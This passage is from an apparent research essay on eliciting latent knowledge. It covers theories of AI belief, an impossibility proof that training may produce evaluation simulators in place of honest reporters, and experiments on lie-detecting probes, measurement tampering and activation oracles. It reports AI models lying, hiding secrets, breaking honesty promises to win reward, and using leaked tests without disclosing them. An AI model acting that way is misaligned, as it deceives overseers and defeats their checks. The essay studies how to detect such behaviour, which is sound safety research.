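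The claim is attractive because it doesn't mention belief, but it is unclear how anyone could establish the correlation for a theft that nobody can see. Demski proposes a single probability distribution over both the predictor's computations and events that people have words for. To translate a computation, one calculates how probable each event is, given that the predictor carried out that computation. In the vault example, the reporter would answer with the probability that the diamond is gone, given the predictor's entire internal state.

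Demski finds this plausible if the distribution is good enough, but getting one is hard. It would have to include unfamiliar ways of describing the world and already relate them to human terms, which is the translation problem again. It might also produce answers that go beyond what the predictor knows, since a better reasoner could draw conclusions from the computation that the predictor never drew. He considers instead using the judgment people would reach if they could study the computation for as long as they liked. This sounds like giving up, since it only tells people to think hard, but he argues that if people would still see no reason to trust some other reporter after all that thought, they could never rationally have trusted it.

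### Which kind of knowledge matters?

A commenter on the post recommended pragmatism. He wrote that people use "know" in different ways in different contexts, and that's fine. Mathematicians may say they know something they can't prove, and someone may say "I knew he was dead, until he showed up on my doorstep." The commenter didn't think this directly helped with ELK. If anything, he thought it made the problem harder, because a reporter would have to understand what sort of knowledge the human was asking for.

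The reply was that this view is usually called *contextualism*. In theories of knowledge, "pragmatism" more often means that knowledge is roughly what the scientific community will eventually agree on. A pragmatist of that kind would have to rule out in principle a predictor whose knowledge goes beyond human science. The commenter said he had in mind something closer to the American philosopher Richard Rorty. The person replying accepted contextualism as a description of how people talk, but thought ELK needed to settle a different question, which is what notion of knowledge is relevant to reducing AI risk. He added that he was unsure.

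Another commenter tried to define knowledge by what it lets someone do. On his definition, a system contains knowledge if the agent that built it can use it to find out which actions will achieve the agent's goals. Alice knows something about cars if she can drive one to the shop, and she knows more if she can get there in a broken one. To compare her knowledge with Bob's, the commenter would give her Bob's goals and see how well she achieved them. The objection was that this comparison requires changing an agent's goals without changing its knowledge, and nobody knows how to do that for a neural network.

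### Information is enough for many decisions

As far as AI risk is concerned, the owner of the vault needs information that tracks tampering, whether or not it counts as a belief. A smoke alarm has no beliefs about fires, but people leave the building when it goes off because it rarely goes off without smoke. Christiano and colleagues use a similar idea in their criteria for knowledge, which depend on whether some feature of the computation tracks the thing in question.

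This deals with the tie in the vault example better than charity did. The predictor's internal state could be interpreted as a belief that there was a diamond on the pedestal or as a belief that there would be a diamond on camera. The owner can instead ask how likely the diamond is to be on the pedestal when that state is active, and this probability doesn't depend on the interpretation. If he knows that good fakes also activate the state, he can send an inspector without deciding what the predictor believes.

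Levinstein and Herrmann describe a case in which the information we get from someone differs from what he believes. Suppose I forecast share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. When he says a price will rise, I forecast a fall. My forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what he tells me, but they are not his beliefs, because he invests his own money on the opposite view. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to make money. Trust also doesn't strictly require the uncle's statements to agree with the facts, as long as people know how the two are related. In the probe experiments, an accuracy of 37% on negated sentences meant that reversing the answers would have given 63%, but the researchers could know that only because they had the correct labels.

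### What the owner loses without belief

A reporter can give useful information without being honest. Honesty means saying what one believes, so if the predictor has no definite beliefs, we cannot train for honesty. We also lose the distinction between a lie and a mistake, which need different remedies. Better information may correct a mistake, but it only helps a liar lie more effectively. Researchers who measure lying, as in *The MASK Benchmark*, first establish what a model believes and then compare its statements with those beliefs.

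A pragmatist could try to recover the difference using information alone. When a reporter misses a theft, developers can check whether the information was in the predictor's internal state. If it was, they should improve the reporter, and if not, the predictor. However, this test makes the reporter responsible for far too much information. The commenter who defined knowledge by its usefulness gave the example of a USB stick with plans for a nuclear weapon in a universe without life. The stick contains information, but nobody knows it. Similarly, the predictor's internal state may include a faint reflection in an early frame from which a brilliant detective could work out the whole theft. It would be odd to blame the reporter for not reporting the theft on that basis.

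To exclude such cases, developers have to ask which information the predictor has extracted and uses in its forecasts. This restores part of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for belief, but not their requirements of coherence and uniformity. I think this is the best version of the pragmatic reply. It requires more than a correlation, but not a complete and unique set of beliefs.

The other drawback is that correlations can fail in new situations. An image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels in sand may learn to recognise the background, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. A reporter's record can become misleading even if the reporter gets no worse. Suppose it misses 5% of tampering and raises a false alarm about 2% of harmless plans. The table uses invented numbers to show how likely tampering is when the reporter reports none.

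| Plans that involve tampering | Tampering that the reporter misses | Chance of tampering after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |

With the costs used earlier, the owner should halt a plan if the chance of tampering is above about 4.8%. When tampering is rare, he can safely act on the reporter's "no". If a search procedure produces plans of which half involve tampering, he should halt even after a "no", though the reporter is as accurate as before. If the search also finds kinds of tampering that the reporter tends to miss, a "no" is very weak evidence against tampering.

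Belief would help here if it gave a reason to expect the correlation to last, but the state's role in the predictor can give that reason whether or not anyone calls the state a belief. If the predictor relies on a state that tracks screens to forecast the picture, training pushes that state towards accuracy, including for kinds of screen that no person has labelled.

The predictor is under pressure to track a fact only if it affects the forecast, so nothing pushes it to track a diamond that no longer does. Saying that the predictor has beliefs about that diamond wouldn't add any information to its internal state.

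## Why a clear question does not guarantee an honest answer

Suppose the predictor relies on a state that tracks screens, and everyone agrees on what "Is there a screen in front of the camera?" means. The owner may still get a false answer, because training may have produced a reporter that answers a different question, such as what a person watching the video would say.

Developers may be able to say which reporter they want, yet use a training method that doesn't favour it over others that do equally well in training. The right reporter is then *unselected*. Quine raised a different difficulty, which is that the target may be *indeterminate*. In that case no fact makes one translation correct, so developers can't say exactly which reporter they want. Friedl and colleagues proved that developers can face the selection problem even when nothing is indeterminate.

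### A setting with nothing to translate

They describe training with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net whose arrows show which variables affect which. Some variables are decisions, which an agent makes, and others are utilities, the scores that training tries to raise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it makes it.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its decision is the answer it gives. Sunshine affects the measurements, but no instrument records it.

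A variable is *observable* for someone who has direct access to its value when deciding, and *latent* for everyone else. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in 1846. Having the data doesn't always make a variable observable. A drone and its operator may receive the same laser scans, but perhaps only the drone can work out the shapes of the objects around it. In the weather example, sunshine is latent for the developers, so they can't check answers about it directly. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

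The setup rules out rival translations. Every variable has a unique name, a question consists of one of those names, and an answer is one of the variable's possible values. The agent's own model contains the same variables as the real environment, and the agent and the developers share a language. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside ontology mismatch, and ask what an honest answer would be if the variable in the question matched nothing in the agent's model. Indeterminacy therefore doesn't cause their impossibility result, but the result doesn't show that indeterminacy is harmless, because they excluded the cases in which it would arise.

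The agent also has definite beliefs, which the paper represents as a second causal diagram with the agent's own probabilities. An appendix on AI belief notes that some philosophers identify beliefs with internal representations and others with patterns of behaviour, and that many theories would allow some AI systems to have beliefs. The paper takes no position on whether such systems have minds.

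They also draw on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two members of the group. Under certain conditions, an agent that adapts almost perfectly to every change in its environment must have an almost accurate model of how that environment works. Real systems don't adapt that well, so the theorem doesn't settle whether today's models have definite beliefs. But it means that doubts about whether models have definite beliefs don't explain the impossibility result either.

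### Why rewarding the truth looks promising

An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best available policy, or rule for answering, under every change in the environment's probabilities. For example, suppose the weather agent learns that the wind gauge is stuck on "no wind", and its score depends on another station's readings. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

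An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess. More exactly, y is an honest answer about a variable Y if, for every possible value y′,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities are the agent's own. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. A referee whose linesmen are always right, but who wrongly thinks someone has bribed them, will also make honest mistakes.

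Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. This suggests that developers could get honesty by rewarding true answers. For example, a referee whose bonus depends on matching an infallible video review does best by calling what he believes.

Economists design similar incentives. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This incentive holds in every auction because the auctioneer hands over the object each time. But developers also want honest answers after training, when no reward depends on them, so the agent has to learn an aim that leads to honesty in new situations.

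### How perfect feedback can produce the wrong agent

Friedl and colleagues call the person or system that scores the answers the *evaluator*. They assume that it scores an answer 1 if the answer matches its own best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, a generalisation of the human simulator.

To see how such an agent could pass training, suppose the evaluator sees only the temperature while the agent sees all three measurements. Every training day is either warm, dry and sunny or cold, wet and overcast. The evaluator infers sunshine from warmth and is right every time. Later there is a cold, dry, sunny day. The agent works out from the lack of rain that the sun is shining, but the evaluator would say it was overcast.

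The proof compares two goals:

- Honest goal: score 1 for giving the most probable value of the sunshine, given what the agent observes, and 0 otherwise.
- Simulation goal: score 1 for giving the evaluator's answer, and 0 otherwise.

It then runs as follows:

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes under any of the training conditions, so both goals reward the same answers there.
2. Consider an agent that pursues the simulation goal perfectly everywhere. In training, it also does perfectly by the honest goal.
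3. A training strategy that is indifferent between all agents that do perfectly in training may therefore produce this one.
4. Under some condition outside training, the evaluator makes a mistake, and this agent repeats it instead of giving its own best guess.

More examples from the same conditions wouldn't help, because the two goals lead to the same answers on all of them. Reinterpreting the agent's "sunshine" as "what the evaluator would call sunshine" wouldn't make the agent honest either, because the question is about the sunshine itself, and the evaluator's verdict is a separate variable in the diagram.

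The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of the earlier theorem, every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. If the training data included cold sunny days that the evaluator labelled overcast, an agent would have to say "overcast" on those days to get a perfect score. Random slips don't necessarily have this effect, because an evaluator who mistypes one answer in fifty is still most likely to give the true answer on any given day.

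### What the theorem doesn't rule out

Step 3 depends heavily on the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may produce either. It follows almost immediately that the strategy may produce the wrong one. Real training methods find some solutions much more easily than others, but a bias towards honesty can't support a guarantee unless developers have reason to believe it exists.

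The theorem also concerns certainty and gives no probability that training will produce a simulator, so it is compatible with a method that almost always produces an honest agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent guided by a world model might do in a new environment, given its past behaviour. According to Friedl and colleagues, those bounds cover only mistaken goals that remain statistically correlated with the intended one. The goal of simulating an evaluator may not meet that condition when the evaluator is reliably wrong.

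One experiment suggests that training can bias a model towards what its evaluator rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

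The result makes it harder to assume that training will favour what the developers intended. But it doesn't show how often a reporter would become a simulator, because these language models were choosing actions rather than reading a predictor's state, and their original training may have rewarded some behaviour that the developers didn't want.

Developers might instead build in a helpful bias. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a system to explain what people write, with "X is true" as one of the possible causes of "Author A wrote X". Because one fact can explain statements from many sources, this training is meant to favour factual explanations over imitation. Whether it does depends partly on assumptions about what training will find. If they hold, the strategy isn't indifferent and the theorem doesn't apply.

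Methods that examine the model's internal computation, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching, could also escape the theorem. Christiano and colleagues think developers need to examine more than a model's behaviour, but they found that examining its computation doesn't automatically help. One of their ideas is to penalise a reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late. A human simulator would seem to need the finished video, while a direct translator could stop once the predictor had worked out that a thief took the diamond.

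In one counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and will steal it only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged the camera, the owner is certain to think the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as the owner's belief is settled can stop earlier than the direct translator, and so gets a smaller penalty.

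### When translation costs more than simulation

Another natural bias is towards simplicity. A human simulator has to model how people think, including how their concepts relate to one another, whereas a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Penalising complexity might therefore favour the translator, especially if developers train a reporter to answer only one question, such as how many people are in a room.

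Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's complexity depends on the human's model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes a room as solid bodies, the translator can count the bodies shaped like people. If it describes molecules, the translator also needs rules for which groups of molecules make up a body. It needs more rules if the predictor describes atoms, and still more if it describes physical fields. The simulator needs none of these rules because it works from the predicted video, which looks the same in every case.

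We can use invented numbers to illustrate where the preference could flip. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million parameters to specify, a translator for solid bodies takes 1 million, and each deeper layer of physics adds 4 million.

| The predictor describes | Parameters for translator | Parameters for simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid bodies | 1 million | 10 million | Translator |
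| Molecules | 5 million | 10 million | Translator |
| Atoms | 9 million | 10 million | Translator |
| Fields | 13 million | 10 million | Simulator |

The question "How many people are in the room?" is equally clear in every row and has the same correct answer. The rows differ only in how hard it is to get that answer from the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the example isn't very realistic and that there can't be new layers of physics forever. They think other differences between human and machine concepts could have the same effect. The argument shows that a preference for simplicity could select the wrong reporter, not that it usually would.

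They also consider using the same parameters to help specify both the translator and the predictor. This might work because a detailed account of how human concepts appear in a predictor reveals a lot about the predictor itself. A human simulator reveals much less, because it would work with almost any predictor that produces video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the real predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. That description could be short even for a huge predictor, such as a simulation of countless atoms that all obey the same few laws.

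Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising slow reporters. A translator may have to consult many variables in a large predictor, but it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while a simulator has to make its own from the video. The penalty would favour the translator if the training questions required inferences that the predictor had already made and that were hard to make from the video. The researchers didn't know how to build a dataset of such questions, but they couldn't rule out that it was possible.

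### Fewer questions and better checks

Narrow elicitation asks fewer questions, which makes them clearer and may let people label more of the answers reliably. But it doesn't answer the impossibility proof or the complexity argument. The proof requires only one question about one latent variable, and the complexity argument applies even with a separate reporter for each question. One trustworthy narrow reporter would be very useful, since developers could then train a general reporter to agree with it, but they would first have to obtain it.

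Better checks address the theorem more directly, because the theorem requires a situation in which the evaluator makes a mistake. In one proposal, a person plans the tampering and labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that people could find. The planner thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and reports that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives an answer that contradicts the planner's label.

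But a better simulator could check for all 100 flaws and match every label. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. Even so, discovering useful patterns by training a network may take fewer resources than getting people to understand them. For example, training a system to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

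Developers could also collect judgments from a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that the model extrapolates to a perfect one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objects that the model might learn to imitate an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in the data but still misses some tampering. Labelling each judgment with the evaluator's quality may not fix this, because the model could learn how the actual data depend on the label and then treat a label for a perfect evaluator, which it has never seen, as an accident. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes a similar approach, training language models on oversight of varying quality in the hope of eliciting what they know about an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection seems to apply to it too, though the failure may not occur.

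Better checks therefore leave fewer situations in which a simulator can mislead the owner, though they fully answer the theorem only if none remain. The pragmatist can accept some remaining failures if no plan will exploit them, but a search for good-looking plans tends to find plans that do.

### How much error the owner can accept

The theorem rules out only certainty, and the pragmatist can reply that safety never required certainty. The owner already accepts a small risk that locks and guards will fail. If developers had good evidence that their method produced an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000, he might reasonably use it. This reply is fair, but it requires evidence about which reporters training tends to produce, and high training scores can't provide that.

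Tolerance also helps with imperfect labels. Suppose the evaluator makes a predictable mistake on 1% of training days. An honest agent scores 99% and a simulator scores 100%, so only the simulator is robustly capable in the theorem's strict sense. Developers who accept a score of 99% allow the honest agent but don't select it, and further training would push towards the simulator.

Whether mistakes after training are acceptable depends on the stakes. *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can collect new data and retrain the system before serious harm occurs. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, roughly proportional to ρk√T, where ρ is the most loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions before new training data take effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ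 is 1 and k is 10, then ignoring constant factors, the total loss is 1,000 units over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple learning problems, but for neural networks the argument is only heuristic.

A warehouse of cheap watches might qualify. If the reporter misses a theft, the next stocktake reveals it, and developers can retrain the reporter on the corrected answer. The vault doesn't, since the owner may lose his only diamond the first time the reporter is wrong. Even in the warehouse, retraining works only if someone eventually discovers the mistakes. If thieves leave replicas that fool the stocktakers every time, the new labels will be wrong in a predictable way, and retraining will reward the reporter for repeating them.

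## What experiments show about answering narrow questions

A reporter may miss a theft because nobody can say what a correct translation would be, or because training selected the wrong reporter. Experimenters can separate these explanations by asking a question with one agreed answer, which they know but keep out of the training. If the method still fails, the cause isn't an unclear question.

Most of these experiments use language models instead of a video predictor, and many use a probe instead of a full reporter. A probe is a small model trained to read a network's internal state, like the ones Levinstein and Herrmann used.

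### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) wrote 12 sets of questions and trained 96 "quirky" models on them. A quirky model makes systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answers correctly otherwise. The researchers trained probes on prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts with it. In training, a probe could succeed by reading off either the truth or what the model was about to output, since the two were the same on those prompts.

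Each probe was scored by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher gets 0.

The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's own outputs scored 1.0 without Bob and 0.2 with him, such a probe would score about 0.91 on Bob's prompts. On questions harder than any in the probes' training, the best method recovered 75%, which would be a score of 0.8 in the same example. So the probes' outputs mostly tracked the truth, though nothing in their training data required this.

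The researchers also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for answers that a model has reached in an unusual way. Their detector flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it would rate an untruthful answer as more anomalous than an ordinary one about 19 times in 20.

These are good results for selection, but the task made success easier. A quirky model has to work out true answers for every prompt without Bob, so training strongly favored representing them. The experimenters also needed answers they could check to score the probes, so their hard questions stand in for questions that nobody can answer.

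### Faking every sensor at once

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of test cases based on the worry that a thief could deceive all of the vault owner's instruments at once. In one of them, the vault is a list in a short computer program, and the diamond is an item on the list. Lines of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" change the list, and then three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's description mentions a diamond. The diamond counts as safe if it is still on the list at the end, so there is no doubt about what "Is the diamond safe?" means.

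The measurements always agree with the facts in the *trusted* cases, which use only simple actions, but may not in the *untrusted* cases. For example, the robber might take the diamond and leave a rock of the same hardness while other code fakes the shine and the description. Developers may use the measurements from both groups, but they learn the facts only for the trusted cases. A method's score is the chance that it rates a case with a real diamond above one whose measurements are all fake.

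One of the better methods uses failed tampering. If the shine reading is positive and the hardness reading isn't, something odd has happened, even if nobody knows what. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to pick out such inconsistent cases and applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. It beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, on stories about an AI that may fake its profits, and on an artificial task about edited texts. It did not help decide whether a program was correct or had merely passed its tests, which is the closest of the four tasks to everyday practice. The researchers gave conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to the ceiling on the diamond programs.

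The stories are more informative about selection. A detector trained on the true answers was almost perfect on them, so the text contained enough information to answer the question. No method without access to those answers came close. Some that learned only from trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate fake profits above real ones. The question was clear enough, but the "true" answers were GPT-4's judgments of whether the profits were real, so the detectors were learning to predict another model's opinion.

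### One probe with two meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed that a probe's training data can cause it to score below 0.5, so such a score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks the model for that value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

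| Who asks | Value of the flag | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe for truth on the first two rows, she is equally training a probe for the required answer, because the flag's value and the answer the game calls for are identical there. In the last two rows they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for detecting truth and its AUROC for detecting the required answer must add up to 1.

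Jayabahu rewarded models for playing the game, then compared probes trained on allies alone with probes trained on both allies and rivals. The scores below measure how well the probes detect the true value when a rival asks.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first training recipe | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
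| Llama-3.1-8B, second training recipe | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, so they were wrong about half the time. The two Llama models started out identical and differed only in details of their training, yet the same kind of probe detected the required answer in one and mostly the truth in the other. The quirky models' probes faced the same ambiguity, but the results here were worse. This is also a small example of the situation in the impossibility theorem, where two goals score equally well in training but later lead to different behavior.

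The game doesn't show that a probe can find what a model has worked out for itself. The prompt states the flag's value, so a probe may just be reading a copy of the prompt. The better probes also had about twice as many training examples, which could account for some of their advantage.

They had true labels for the rival cases too, but the vault's owner has none for a perfect swap. A similar objection applies more strongly to *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which reports eliciting hidden knowledge with 84.7% accuracy. Its method uses the correct answer as an input to choose which internal features to strengthen, so it can't help anyone who doesn't already know the answer. The paper also calls a drop in false alarms from 28.4% to 12.7% a 34% reduction, when it is about 55%.

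### Facts, flattery and role-play

If language models represent truth in a single way, a probe trained on one subject should work on every other subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with statements that were true by definition, observation or logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

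The probes did much worse on flattery. The researchers asked a model science questions, then asked them again, adding that the user was an expert who favoured a particular answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 at spotting when the model switched to the user's choice. They did no better when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements broke the instructions.

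A probe trained on all the subjects together did well on all of them. So the model contained a pattern that tracked truth across all the subjects, and the narrower training had not found it. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised patterns coexist.

Probes trained on different subjects resemble rival translations. They agree on easy questions, such as those about triangles and boiling water, but the choice between them still matters. When a user claims to have a doctorate, some probes misjudge whether the model is giving the answer it would otherwise have given, even though that question is about as definite as any question about a model. The probes' agreement on easy questions was therefore poor evidence that they would agree on this one.

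The model did not seem to rely on the pattern that worked everywhere. Strengthening the specialised patterns made the model more confident in correct answers, while strengthening the general one made it slightly worse. A developer who wants a pattern that the model uses may therefore have to give up some generality.

Other researchers have found the same drop outside the training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes ranked familiar examples perfectly, but the best score on two unfamiliar sets combined was 0.722. Nearly all of the drop came from role-play, where the best probe scored 0.706. An earlier probe on a larger model had scored 0.964 on the same role-play examples, so model size may matter.

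### The same denial, honest or not

The sentence "I do not know the answer" looks the same whether a model is lying or telling the truth. The public benchmark Liars' Bench contains many such denials, including false ones about hazardous questions that the model has shown it can answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on these, a standard probe for one Llama model had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

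A high score would have been hard to interpret too. Almost all the lies in this part of the benchmark are denials and many of the honest replies aren't, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without looking inside the model. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with identical wording. They used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question and measured how the model's internal state differed between the two groups. The difference separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

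Besides ranking lies correctly, a detector also needs a threshold at which its owner should act. A similar probe, applied to the middle of the Llama model, ranked the false denials well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's usual threshold. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

A model trained to hide something is harder to test. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and it may just be saying so by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found little evidence that most of the earlier test models believed the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals what they believe. One believes the user is a woman, so it uses feminine endings when it translates the user's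 English into French, but it then denies having any information about the user's gender.

Three of their detectors read internal states or the probabilities of follow-up answers. On models that were merely told to lie, these detectors had a typical balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would give 0.50. On the new models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Another AI that read the models' written reasoning still scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

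By October 2026, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) had reported a much stronger result. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Half of the conversations contain a lie, which a reader can spot from the conversation itself or from common knowledge. They tested their most flexible probe, which reads many layers and many words at once, on two models that deny, in the same words, having a certain hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal. The probe told the true and false denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training data, it caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

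This is the best evidence so far that wider training data can fix a failure of selection, and it fits the finding that a probe needs training on many kinds of truth to learn a general one. But the probe might be responding to the hidden goal rather than to the falsehood, since a model may represent its hidden goal when a question touches on it. The difference doesn't matter for catching hidden goals, but it would matter if someone used the probe to detect other kinds of lie.

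If half the plans a search produced involved tampering, a plan that passed even a detector this good would still have about a 5.8% chance of involving tampering. That is above the owner's threshold for halting, so he couldn't trust a pass.

### Guessing a secret

Those detectors only have to identify whether an answer is a lie, but the owner would also like to know the truth. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a particular word, an encoded instruction, and the user's gender. Each model used its secret in ordinary conversation and denied it when asked. A smaller AI, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret with or without various tools.

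Tools that read the models' internal states improved guesses about the models' secrets in most settings. The researchers also applied these tools to the original models, which had no secrets, and found almost no benefit, so the improvement came from something the secret-keeping models had learned. The readings could still mislead, since for one model they sometimes included words for both genders.

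The most effective methods had each model continue a partly written conversation instead of asking it for the secret, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. Tools that read the models' internal states did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so its state at that moment may not contain it. A developer who reads a predictor's state at the wrong point could likewise conclude that it has no information about a theft.

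The researchers also told the auditor what sort of secret each model had, and for gender it only had to choose between two options. An audit like this helps an owner who already suspects a screen in front of his camera, but does little for one who hasn't thought of that trick. The test models may also have been unusually easy to audit, since each learned its secret in one short round of training.

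Models also leave out information that nobody trained them to hide. Cywiński and colleagues cite earlier work in which models solved coding problems using leaked test cases and didn't disclose it. Translation was no obstacle to reporting this, because "Did you use the leaked tests?" is a yes-or-no question in terms any programmer understands. But a reporter that only answers questions wouldn't help unless someone thought to ask.

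### Putting internal states into words

The closest thing to the reporter in the vault story is an *activation oracle*, a language model that takes in another model's internal states and a question in plain English, then answers the question. As *Activation Oracles* (2025) explains, its training includes sorting examples into two classes, identifying the words that came before or after a given point, and answering questions about the other model's instructions. The trainers know the right answers because they have the text the other model was reading.

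That leaves room for a version of the human simulator. An oracle could recover the text from the internal state and then answer as a sensible reader of the text would. In training, this would work as well as reporting the model's own interpretation of the text. The answers would differ only where the model had detected something the reader would miss, and those are the cases an overseer cares about. This argument is based on how the training works, and the oracles may not behave that way.

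Another approach needs no questions or answers. One model describes an internal state in words, a second tries to rebuild the state from the description, and both are trained to bring the rebuilt state closer to the original. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises tests of this method on three of Anthropic's models. The descriptions were readable and informative, but they also contained false claims about the text the model had read, and further training did not make these less frequent. The training only requires a description from which the second model can rebuild the state, so a false sentence can suffice if the two models have come to use it as a code. Similarly, a Gödelizer's answers can be true under a dictionary that no English speaker has.

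An owner could tolerate some false answers if the oracle reliably reported how confident it was, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives little hope of that for now. In some oracles, the internal pattern associated with high stated confidence is almost unrelated to the pattern associated with correct answers. The owner therefore can't use a report of "90% sure" to weigh the consequences of an error until he has measured how often such answers are right, using cases he can check.

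The wording of a question can also build in an assumption. To find out whether a model could tell that it was in a test, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". The paper tried the options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last, and in some runs forced it to pick one of the two words. An oracle forced to choose will do so even if the model has no view on the matter, so its choice can't show that the model had a belief.

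An oracle's failure to report information also doesn't show that the information is missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an internal state contains from what an oracle can express, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If such an oracle reported no sign of a screen, the owner wouldn't know whether the predictor had missed the screen or the oracle couldn't express it.

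All of these experiments tested concepts that people already had, in models that had learned from human writing, so it isn't surprising that the models' internal states line up fairly well with words such as "true", "female" and "diamond". A predictor trained only on video might track screens in a way that matches no human word, and these experiments don't show whether a probe or an oracle could translate that. The owner's question would be just as clear, and researchers could test this case directly. They could train a predictor on video alone, film some scenes with a hidden screen and some without, and see whether a reporter trained only on the obvious cases could tell which scenes had a screen.
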